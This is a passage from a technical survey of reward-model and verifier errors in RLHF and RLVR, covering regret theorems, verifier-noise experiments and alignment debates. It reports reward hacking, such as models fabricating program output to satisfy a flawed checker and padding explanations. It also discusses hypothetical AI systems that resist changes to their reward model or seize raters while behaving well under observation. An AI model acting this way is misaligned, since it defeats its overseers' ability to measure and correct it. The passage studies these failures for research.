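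The search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so it can't rule out rare extreme scores. A distribution over a finite set of texts can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but it can resemble a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters. If the tails of these models are typical, heavy tails do not explain the measured falls in gold score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a proxy's errors depend on the true reward, so that the answers it overrates most also tend to be bad.

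Competition for limited resources is one way that maximising a proxy could lower the true reward, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued in 2020. Suppose a writer has ten hours to divide between accuracy and clarity, and the true reward is the square root of the hours spent on accuracy plus the square root of the hours spent on clarity. Five hours on each gives 4.47. A proxy that measures only accuracy is highest when all ten hours go to accuracy, and the true reward then falls to 3.16, even though no score is extreme.

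Clipping the proxy at a maximum value prevents the heavy-tailed failure. But if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as profits from trading shares are, clipping gives the system no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

### How much a designer would have to specify

The theorems so far concern the size and location of errors. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for a very capable system to maximise the proxy safely. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and a proxy that the designer fixes before the system learns about its environment.

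Marklund and colleagues compare two robots. One is controlled by a random, untrained network and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is highly capable and maximises a random reward function, so it would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, which is likely to be far worse. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ set between the performance levels of the two robots.

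Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the information, in bits, that a safe proxy $\hat r$ contains about the true reward $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

Here $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable system maximises the best reward function one could choose in complete ignorance. $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and the KL divergence between the two coins is roughly $V^\dagger$ times the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The other factor arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the system will be able to attain. If a capable system can attain any given outcome with probability $p_{\text{att}}$, the designer has to list about $1/p_{\text{att}}$ safe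 outcomes before reaching an attainable one.

For example, with $V^\dagger=0.5$, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2=0.001$ and $p_{\text{att}}$ equal to one in a million, the second factor is about 4 bits and the total is about 4 million bits. Ranking nine answers conveys at most $\log_2 9!$, or 18.5 bits, so the InstructGPT rankings for 33,000 prompts contain at most about 610,000 bits. A reward model also draws on the human writing in its pretraining data, which contains far more information about what people value, so this shortfall doesn't show that real reward models are unsafe. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent maintaining an organisation's software, a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

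The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent of one another and of what the system can attain. Under the first assumption, the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another, so a long list is unavoidable. Similarly, labels on some texts do not limit the verdicts on the rest.

To allow for some generalisation, Marklund and colleagues divide outcomes into cells and assume that the reward is constant within each cell and independent between cells. They argue that $p_{\text{att}}$ may be just as small for a cell as for a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. If a system can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them, grouping the outcomes does not increase $p_{\text{att}}$.

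That is a strong condition. One cell might contain every future in which an electricity grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt. A capable system could nearly always reach some outcome in that cell, so $p_{\text{att}}$ would be close to 1 and the limit in the example would fall from 4 million bits to 4 bits. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective from modern industrial development, but whether the number of bits is prohibitive depends on how broadly a reward model can generalise.

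Marklund and colleagues also show, in what they call Goldilocks' Law, that a proxy with little information can be useful if the system is limited. They limit it with a KL penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy with at most that much information, and a strength of optimisation, that together do better than those policies, provided that the true rewards of those policies sometimes differ. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right strength. The penalty works here because the theorem needs only one suitable proxy and assumes a finite number of policies and outcomes, which excludes the unlimited scores that Kwa and colleagues consider. The result agrees with the measured gold scores, which rose before they fell.

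Because limiting a system also limits its value, they suggest updating the proxy while the system acts. The designer can then respond to what the system does, and the system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, so the designer doesn't have to list every contingency in advance. Their theorem no longer applies when the proxy is updated this way.

### Correcting the reward model as the policy moves

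Labelling during training also improves the regret bound, because the coverage factor of $\hat\pi$ becomes 1 if people label its own answers. If the policy always answers from the rare region, the first label would reveal the error. With data from the original distribution, it would take about three million answers to have a 95% chance of including one from that region.

If people can grade answers accurately, they can estimate a policy's true reward without any assumption about the network. With true rewards between 0 and 1, the average of 10,000 independent grades has a standard error of at most 0.005. The estimate holds only for the policy that gave those answers, so further training requires new grades. The grades also do not cover the answers of the best policy $\pi^*$, so the first term of the regret bound remains.

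Labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones. They retrain the reward model with more weight on comparisons that the current policy would be likely to generate. If $\pi_1$ gave the original answers and $\pi_i$ is the current policy, the weight for a chosen answer $y^w$ and a rejected answer $y^l$ is

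$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y^w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^l\mid x)}.$$

On average, the weighted loss on the old comparisons equals the ordinary loss on comparisons between new answers. The weighting matters if the network cannot represent the true reward exactly. Without it, even unlimited data would select the network that fits the original policy's answers best, which may not be the one that fits the current policy's answers best. In a two-dimensional example with a reward network of four hidden units, ordinary training stalled, while three rounds of reweighting came close to the best policy.

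Reweighting can't correct the reward model in the rare region if the original comparisons contain no answers from it, which happens about 90% of the time with 100,000 answers. If they do contain some, a pair of answers from the region gets a weight of $10^{12}$ once the policy has moved entirely into it, so a few comparisons determine the fit. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to the largest weight. Language models satisfy the formal requirement that every new answer had some probability under the old policy, but this doesn't keep the weights small. Ackermann and colleagues also note that correcting the reward model doesn't guarantee that the policy will reach the optimum.

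In the experiments with language models, the weights were flattened, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of a trillion into about 1.03, so most comparisons counted almost equally. Even so, summaries from a 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time when judged by a gold model, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. But the method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy each time it retrains the reward model. In a comparison based on single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from moving the reference point rather than from reweighting.

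In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyse a reward model that is trained from the start for the policy it will produce. Since that policy multiplies probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, they weight the training examples in the same way, which makes errors on high-reward inputs count for more. Their inputs are lists of $d$ normally distributed numbers, and the true reward depends on a single hidden direction. A network with one hidden layer has to find this direction first and then fit the reward along it.

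The best $\beta$ differs between the two stages. While the network is learning the direction, a very small $\beta$ would let a few misleading high-reward examples dominate. Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant fraction of the hidden units learn the direction at any fixed $\beta$ above a threshold that doesn't grow with $d$. After this stage, engineers can lower $\beta$ to get a policy that concentrates more on high rewards.

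A lower $\beta$ also magnifies the remaining errors, by an amount that depends on the source of the weights. If they come from the observed rewards and the true reward has a simple rounded peak, halving $\beta$ multiplies the part of the bound due to finite data by 2.6, which takes about 45 times as many examples to offset. If the weights come from an earlier, imperfect proxy, the bound can worsen much faster, because the proxy may concentrate the weights on the wrong inputs. For a network whose units vary in ten directions, the general bound grows by a factor of 11, which would take about 16,000 times as many examples to offset. These are upper bounds, and they omit a coverage term, which measures how well the weighted data cover the inputs that the ideal and learned policies favour.

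Higuchi and colleagues therefore recommend first setting a limit on the learning error, then choosing, from the values of $\beta$ that satisfy it, the one whose policy comes closest to the intended policy. With less data or a worse proxy, fewer low values of $\beta$ satisfy the limit, so the policy has to stay closer to the reference model.

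## Learned and imperfect verifiers, 2021 to 2026

Nobody can look up the true reward of a chat answer, so errors in a preference model are hard to find. But a short program can check the final answer to a school mathematics problem. Researchers first used such programs to label data for networks that predict whether a solution is correct, and later used the programs' output as the reward.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) noted that language models write a solution token by token and can't go back to fix a mistake. They estimated by naive extrapolation that fine-tuning alone would require a model with $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 school math problems. So they had a fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer,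 and trained a second network, the verifier, to predict the labels. On new problems, the verifier selected the solution it scored highest out of 100. With 6 billion parameters, this method slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion.

Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400 per problem, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which a larger search is more likely to find. They also found that a small verifier paired with a large generator worked much better than the reverse, and suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics.

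### Two sources of error

The labelling program judged final answers, and some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Let $v^*(y)$ be 1 if a solution $y$ is correct throughout and 0 otherwise, let $c(y)$ be the program's verdict, and let $\hat v(y)$ be the network's score. Then

$$|\hat v(y)-v^*(y)|\;\le\;|\hat v(y)-c(y)|+|c(y)-v^*(y)|.$$

The first term on the right is the network's error in imitating the program, including approximation error, estimation error and any errors on unfamiliar solutions. The second term is the difference between what the program checks and what the designer wants. If engineers use the program directly, the first term is zero for every solution, including those unlike any training data, but the second remains.

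A universal approximation theorem concerns only the first term, the network's error in copying the program. On a yes-or-no question, a random guess is right half the time, and a network that copied the program perfectly would accept every correct guess. The network's error can also offset the program's. In one hand-picked example from Cobbe and colleagues, the program would have accepted a solution with the right answer and faulty reasoning, but the verifier gave it a low score.

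### Random errors

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the policy directly on a checker's verdicts. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the policy write a group of answers to each problem and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group.

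Suppose the checker flips each verdict with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the answer. A correct answer then scores $1-\varepsilon$ on average and a wrong one $\varepsilon$. A policy that is right with probability $p$ has an average reported reward of $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$, which rises with $p$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one half. In that case, the flips shrink the reward differences between policies but don't change which policy is best.

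*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) tested this on GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter model. Hou trained separate copies of the model for 80 steps, each with one of three checkers: an exact grader, the same grader with 10% of its verdicts flipped, and a checker that rewarded the required answer format whether or not the answer was correct. Hou measured the accuracy of every trained model with the exact grader, and also used the three checkers to pick one of 32 answers from the untrained model.

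| Checker | Accuracy after training on it (%) | Accuracy when it picks from 32 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 20.9 |
| Exact | 44.4 | 77.2 |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 42.1 and 45.9 | 53.1 |
| Format only | 26.0 and 22.5 | 21.3 |

Paired figures come from two training runs. The columns use different questions, so figures are only comparable within a column. Training with 10% flips kept 91% and 106% of the gain from exact training, while the format reward kept 30% and 16%. With 30% flips, the two runs kept 61% and 83%, measured earlier in training and on other questions.

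GRPO's normalisation does not exactly cancel the average effect of the flips, because $s$ comes from the noisy rewards and the noise makes it larger. Hou's claim that the cancellation is exact, leaving only extra variance, is therefore too strong. With $p=0.2$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a large group, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers falls from 2.5 to 1.8. Correct answers still have a higher average advantage, and the optimiser partly compensates for smaller gradients, so one would expect a small loss.

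Flipped verdicts do more damage when the checker selects an answer, because no averaging reduces the errors. If only one of 32 answers is correct and the checker flips 10% of its verdicts, it accepts about three wrong answers. A random choice among the accepted answers is correct only 27% of the time, compared with 100% for an exact checker.

Hou used a hash of the text to decide each flip, so the same answer to the same question always got the same verdict. But changing a single character redrew the flip, which left no pattern for the policy to learn.

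The study covers one small model and short training runs, with only one run on the exact grader. It also shows how easily the effect of a flawed reward can go unnoticed. Hou at first validated the format-only runs with the same reward used to train them, and the measured accuracy was near 100% at every step.

### Errors with a pattern

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier's error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. The rates of false acceptance and false rejection then stay constant during training. A systematic error depends on what the policy writes, so its rate can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid it.

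They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums such as $332.419-993.538+740.756$, for which an exact checker is easy to write, and added one flaw to the checker at a time. Moderate random noise only delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers that used a common piece of mathematical formatting also only delayed it, since the models first dropped the formatting and then learned to add.

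False acceptances did lasting damage. When the checker also accepted answers close to the correct one, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and they stopped improving well below the level that clean training reached. Egashira and colleagues also made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off. When it was "python", they wrote a program and made up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. In one example, a model gave the sum above as $-33.054$, when it is 79.637.

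The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In one comparison, accuracy collapsed when the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, but only plateaued when it accepted them on both sides, even though its error rate was then strictly higher. The experiments used arithmetic problems and checkers with deliberately added flaws so that the true reward could be measured. They did not measure how often real checkers have such flaws.

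### Which errors attract a policy

A simple model of training by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, accounts for much of this. Give each possible answer $y$ its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, and let the softmax function turn these numbers into probabilities. Under very small gradient steps,

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reported reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reported reward.

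An error pushes the policy towards a wrong answer only if it raises that answer's reward above the policy's average. A consistent false acceptance can do this because it gives the wrong answer the full score of 1 every time. False rejections push the policy away from some correct answers, which does little harm if it can find others. Random flips don't favour wrong answers when they average out. With 10% flips, for example, a wrong answer scores 0.1 on average, which is never more than the policy's average.

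The factor $\pi(y)$ means that the policy must also be able to reach an answer for an error on it to matter. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable answers have a negligible effect, even if training uses exact gradients that take every answer into account. The earlier worst-case regret theorems concern a policy that has fully maximised the reward, and training may take a very long time to produce such a policy.

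The guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. For rewards between $-1$ and 1 and answer features of length 1, the theorem guarantees that the effect on the policy stays below 1% for one unit of training time if the wrongly scored answers have a total initial probability below about $4.5\times10^{-7}$. For two units, this threshold drops to $2\times10^{-11}$. The effect may also stay small at much higher probabilities, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Real networks also share weights between answers, so reinforcing one answer can make similar ones more likely. That may be why a rare pattern of errors could still take over in the arithmetic experiments.

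Some reward errors help training. Suppose the policy rarely produces the best answer, worth 1, and often produces a mediocre one, worth 0.8, while all other answers are worth $-1$. With accurate rewards, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre answer. This makes the best answer even rarer, so the policy can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. If the mediocre answer is wrongly scored $-1$, the policy moves directly to the best one.

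Partial credit can cause the same stall. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write answers that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both. When the two were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed.

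The theorems assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a neural network. As a practical test, Shang and colleagues changed the usual accuracy score for reward models so that ranking mistakes among answers that score below the policy's average don't count. The new score was usually a better predictor of which reward model would train the best policy, but in the main tests its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

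### Damaging an exact checker on purpose

Most exact checkers evaluate only the outcome. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) presents one that also evaluates the reasons given for it. The tasks use small programs that allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the target and the user's role. The model must explain a decision by naming the features responsible. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a computer can find every minimal set of features whose values settle a decision regardless of the others.

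The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a complete reason that the model cites. It subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on either this reward or a damaged version of it, then tested the trained model on 96 cases from programs outside the training set. The true reward was 0.731 before training.

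| Checker used in training | Reported reward at the end | True reward on the 96 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated: one rule missing | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 1.00 | 0.865 |
| Coarse: confuses related features | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.81 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.678, 0.648 |
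| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.46 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.00 | 0.714 |
| Checks only recall | 1.00 | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 |

Each pair of figures comes from two runs. The reported rewards were measured during training on different cases, so the gap between the columns is only a rough guide.

The outdated checker did no measurable harm, even though it gave some of the lowest rewards. Its reward levels were wrong, but it ranked explanations almost correctly, and GRPO-style training compares answers within a group. The language-model judge and the first run of the coarse checker also did no measurable harm. In the coarse checker's second run, the harm was slightly larger than the margin that Arunkumar and colleagues had set for a harmless flaw.

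The checkers that ignored precision did the most damage relative to how often they misranked explanations. If three features settle a decision, an explanation that cites those three and five others has a precision of 3/8, a recall of 1 and a true score of 0.55. A checker that tests only whether the cited features settle the decision gives it the maximum score. During training, the models cited more and more features, up to an average of 8.6 out of ten. In the first run with this checker, its reward was 0.940, while the true reward on the same 96 cases was 0.667.

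Checking only the decision gave the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, because it already got nearly every decision right and so all the answers in a group scored 1.

The results for random misreading look worse than Hou's because each feature can be misread separately. When each feature has a 15% chance of being misread, about 80% of explanations contain at least one misread feature. The true reward is also a ratio of counts, so averaging over the misreadings doesn't simply rescale it, whereas it would simply rescale a pass-or-fail verdict.

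Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The rate was 50% for the decision-only checker, 21% for the one that tested whether the cited features settled the decision, and 3% for the coarse one. They found that damage depended on this rate, on how many training steps carried any signal, and on whether the checker tended to score explanations too high. Checkers that did caused 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking.

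The damage was smaller in other set-ups. In ten runs with different software, and in some cases a different model, the checker that ignored irrelevant features always lowered the final true reward relative to exact training, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Several planned tests failed to explain the difference. All these models had about 4 billion parameters, and several flaws in the table were tested in only one training run.

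### Rewards from camera images

For most physical tasks, no program can determine exactly from a scene whether the task succeeded. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Robometer, a reward model that estimates from eight video frames whether a robot has followed an instruction. In simulation, they gave a robot arm the task of opening the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The simulator recorded which drawer moved, providing an exact measure of success that was not available to Robometer.

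Training on the reward model Robometer raised the success rate from 17.2% to 27.4%. It also raised the share of attempts that failed and opened the upper drawer, the wrong one, from 14.1% to 25.0%. Training on the simulator's measure raised success to 31.1% and wrong-drawer failures to only 15.7%, an increase within the margin of error. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same effect as Robometer. On a physical robot, with 120 attempts per condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer and to 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure.

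Engineers would normally check that the reward model separates successes from failures and that success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. A randomly chosen success from the initial policy outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But 83% of those failures were attempts that opened neither drawer far enough, which Robometer easily recognised as failures. Successes outscored attempts that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, close to chance.

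The rule from Shang and colleagues' model predicts the increase. Robometer's average score was 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Both outcomes scored above average, so both became more common as the policy produced fewer low-scoring failures. Luo and colleagues used a version of the rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of cubes would lead a robot to stack the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

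This test needs only attempts by the initial policy, but someone has to know which failure to look for and label it. Its predictions held in all nine main studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. One repair needed no outcome labels. After each attempt, the simulator returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting place, and Robometer scored the new images. Opening the upper drawer then earned an average score of 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points. The repair requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, at least during training.

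Luo and colleagues also trained a separate verifier for the drawer task on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. Of these, 288 came from earlier development work and included attempts by policies already optimised against learned rewards, so the data could contain the kinds of mistake that optimisation produces. The verifier was a logistic classifier that used 256 numbers computed from the robot's cameras. It separates successes from failures with a single flat boundary, so it is not a universal approximator of functions of those numbers. It is also far less flexible than Robometer, a network with about 4 billion parameters.

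The simpler verifier nevertheless produced the better policy. When training started from another policy, which had already been trained against learned rewards, Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points. The simpler verifier raised success by 15.8 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by $-1.2$ points, which is within the margin of error. It had given the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for all attempts, so the rule predicted that these failures would not increase.

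The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of including optimised policies in the data, because the verifier also had different inputs and exact labels for this task. The verifier works as a control for one drawer layout, whereas Robometer is meant to judge many tasks from an instruction. The full experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and the physical trials cover only the drawer.

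## How the gap is used in arguments about AI alignment, 2021 to 2026

People on both sides of the debate about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) have cited universal approximation theorems. Some conclude that networks can learn to extrapolate. Others conclude that a learned reward must fail once a policy optimises it, or even that every capable network is uncontrollable.

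### Approximating extrapolation itself

*The Extrapolation Problem*, an essay that appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2021, argues that today's networks cannot extrapolate and that extra data only widens the region in which they interpolate. A reader objected that networks are universal approximators, so a large enough network with the right weights could approximate the act of extrapolating. Spelled out, the objection runs as follows:

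1. Some rule takes a dataset and a new input and returns the right prediction, even far from the data.
2. The rule is continuous, and the datasets and inputs of interest form a compact set.
3. By the universal approximation theorem, some network comes as close to the rule as we like.
4. Networks can therefore extrapolate.

The answer-length example meets the first two premises if we know that the reward is quadratic. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the exact grades of answers that are zero pages, half a page and one page long. The reward at six pages is then $55a-120b+66c$, and the actual grades of 0, 1.75 and 3 give the correct value of $-12$. A similar formula works for every other length, so some network that takes the three grades and a length as inputs can approximate the whole rule.

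Another commenter replied that the theorem has to hold for all functions, whereas extrapolating means guessing a specific one. A third, who teaches machine learning, added that the theorem assumes a bounded domain, so it is basically about interpolation. The bounded domain doesn't defeat the argument, because grades and lengths are bounded too. Six pages is far from the graded lengths, but it is still within the domain of a network built to cover lengths up to six pages.

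The point about guessing is harder to answer. A rule that continues the straight line through the last two grades is also continuous, and it predicts $11c-10b=15.5$ at six pages. Some network approximates that rule just as well. Step 3 is therefore true of both good and bad rules, and step 4 is true only in the sense that a suitable network exists. The reader who made the argument conceded this from the start, writing that no algorithm is guaranteed to find the right weights. A later appeal to Turing completeness has the same limit. If a program for extrapolating exists, some transformer can run it, but we still have to find that transformer.

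The same reader suggested that pretraining could find it by teaching a network what the data in a domain usually look like. In the length example, engineers could train a network on thousands of rewards whose values they know up to six pages. If those rewards were all quadratic, the network would probably learn something close to the quadratic rule. It would then do well on a new quadratic reward and badly on one that levels off after a page. By the two-point proof, if two rewards produce the same grades but differ at six pages, no rule can be right about both.

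The essay also overstates its case. Xu and colleagues identified conditions under which networks trained by gradient descent do extrapolate, such as when the target function is linear and the training data covers enough directions.

### From no guarantee to failure

The worried argument also has four steps:

1. What engineers can prove or measure about a reward model's accuracy holds on average over its training distribution.
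2. Optimisation moves the policy towards answers that are rare or absent in that distribution.
3. Nothing therefore guarantees that the reward model is accurate where the policy ends up.
4. The reward model will fail there, and the policy will do badly.

The first three steps are reasonable for a frozen reward model and a policy that is free to change, but the fourth doesn't follow from them, because the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove failure. In the length example, the eleven-unit network had no guarantee beyond one page either, and the policy that optimised it had a regret of only 1. Step 4 also needs the premise that some bad answers the policy can produce score higher than all the good ones, and that the policy finds them.

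Optimisation alone supports only part of the argument for concern. Suppose a policy chooses among equally good plans, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring plan will be overrated by about 3.2 on average if there are a thousand plans, and by about 4.9 if there are a million. But choosing it is no worse than choosing any other, because the plans are equally good. The argument also depends on the reward model making large errors on bad plans in particular.

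Experiments have supplied that premise for particular systems, including the frozen Atari reward models and Robometer. Making the case more generally would require training many reward models from different starting points, optimising a policy against each, and reliably measuring how often the true reward fell and how that frequency changes as the models grow. The worst-case regret theorems can't substitute for these experiments because they don't establish how often training produces a harmful reward model.

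Reward model hacking is a more specific version of this worry, for systems that can plan. Suppose people could judge every outcome perfectly, but each judgement is expensive, so engineers train a reward model alongside the policy. Suppose also that the policy's only aim is to maximise the reward model's score. If it can plan, it can work out sequences of actions it has never tried. In an extreme case, it might read the reward model's weights, use gradient descent to find situations with extremely high scores, and look for actions that lead to them. People may not judge those situations to be good, just as searching this way for the picture that an image classifier rates as most dog-like doesn't produce a picture of a dog.

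Labelling during training comes too late if a plan does irreversible harm the first time the system carries it out. The system might also foresee that people will change the reward model, and try to stop them if the current model gives that change a low score.

This argument still depends on the missing premise. It assumes that the highest-scoring reachable situation is strange, and that strange situations are mostly bad for people. Better reward models might be robust enough that the situations they score highest are good ones. Some optimists add that a planner that exploits noise in its reward model would act incoherently, so a poor reward model would limit how effectively the system could pursue any goal. That may be true of errors that resemble noise, but the robots trained on Robometer were still quite competent when they opened the wrong drawer.

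### Must a proxy be nearly right everywhere?

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 LessWrong dialogue, starts from a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that human raters make systematic errors and that a system that perfectly maximised their ratings would kill them. One participant asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. The other replies that small errors are fine, but the model has to be approximately right everywhere, and human ratings sometimes differ wildly from what people want.

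The $2\varepsilon$ bound shows that it is enough for a reward model to be nearly right everywhere, but that much accuracy isn't necessary. The second participant makes an exception for situations where the learned and true rewards are both very low, but errors can be harmless in other cases too. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 10 and the model scores it 9. The model can give a worthless answer a score of 8, an error of 8, and the policy still won't choose it. Underrating a mediocre answer also does no harm. The only requirement is that no bad answer within the policy's reach outscores every good one. This is a much weaker condition than accuracy everywhere, but it still covers every answer the policy can reach, so no ordinary sample can confirm it.

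The questioner offers a counterexample to the idea that the danger lies in unfamiliar situations. At 20, he decided to maximise the number of pages he read per day, and he drifted towards light, easy books. These were ordinary books within his reach, and he could read more pages of them per day than of better books.

In the comments, a reader who had worked on theorems about heavy-tailed errors objected that a proxy can have large errors and still lead to unlimited true reward, as happens when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Someone replied that treating the proxy as the true reward plus an error assumes too much, because it makes the true reward a component of the proxy everywhere. If we instead take two arbitrary functions and call their difference the error, maximising one tends to select a large error. The first commenter answered that two arbitrary functions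 are a poor comparison, because training gives the proxy real features in common with the true reward. Who is right depends on whether those shared features still determine the proxy's score in the states the policy reaches, which neither commenter had measured.

The dialogue also distinguishes having a concept from pursuing it. Suppose an AI system sees a trillion examples of happy people. The second participant expects it to form a roughly human concept of happiness, even without labels, but doubts that training on ratings would make it pursue happiness. Whenever ratings and happiness differ during training, pursuing ratings earns more reward. Once deployed, a system that pursues ratings might lock the raters into suits that make them press the thumbs-up button.

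The questioner objects that training would heavily penalise such behaviour, and that the system might learn simple aversions, such as to hurting people, before it understands how ratings arise. His partner replies that a capable system could tell simulation from reality. Seizing simulated raters would earn a bad rating from the real ones, so a system that behaves well in simulation could still seize the real raters later. The questioner tentatively accepts the argument but expects real systems to be strange in ways nobody predicted.

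Universal approximation gives no reason to expect a model to aim at happiness rather than at the rating process, just as it gives none to expect correctness rather than length. If raters never made mistakes, the data would fit both aims equally well, but the second participant would still expect the two to generalise differently after training.

### The objective-satisfaction assumption

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, criticise what they call the objective-satisfaction assumption, the belief that training produces a model that actually satisfies its objective. Let $L$ be the loss on the inputs that the model will meet in use, $\hat f$ the trained model and $f^*$ the best of all possible functions. Let $f_1$ be the best network in the class and $f_2$ the network that fits the training data best. The assumption is that $L(\hat f)=L(f^*)$, and they split the shortfall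 into three parts:

$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)=\underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(f_2)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{L(f_2)-L(f_1)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{L(f_1)-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

Some researchers read universal approximation theorems as support for the conjecture that the approximation error vanishes as networks become infinitely large. They conclude that this assumption almost surely fails in practice, because real networks and datasets are finite and training stops before it reaches the optimum.

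That conclusion is right, but they are wrong to state that none of the three terms can be negative. The optimisation term can be negative because the network that fits the training data best may overfit. If $L(f_2)=0.15$ and early stopping gives $L(\hat f)=0.12$, the optimisation error is $0.12-0.15=-0.03$.

A bigger problem is that the assumption fails even if the shortfall is one part in a billion, so its failure is weak evidence of harm. To connect the failure to harm, Maier and colleagues add that every formal objective differs from what the developer wants, then apply theorems on Goodhart's law by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka. In the cases those theorems cover, optimisation stays useful if the true goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy between goal and proxy. As the discrepancy's tail gets heavier, optimisation can become useless or harmful. Maier and colleagues call the harmful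 case, strong Goodhart, a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because the proxy leaves many dimensions unconstrained and the discrepancy can grow along any of them.

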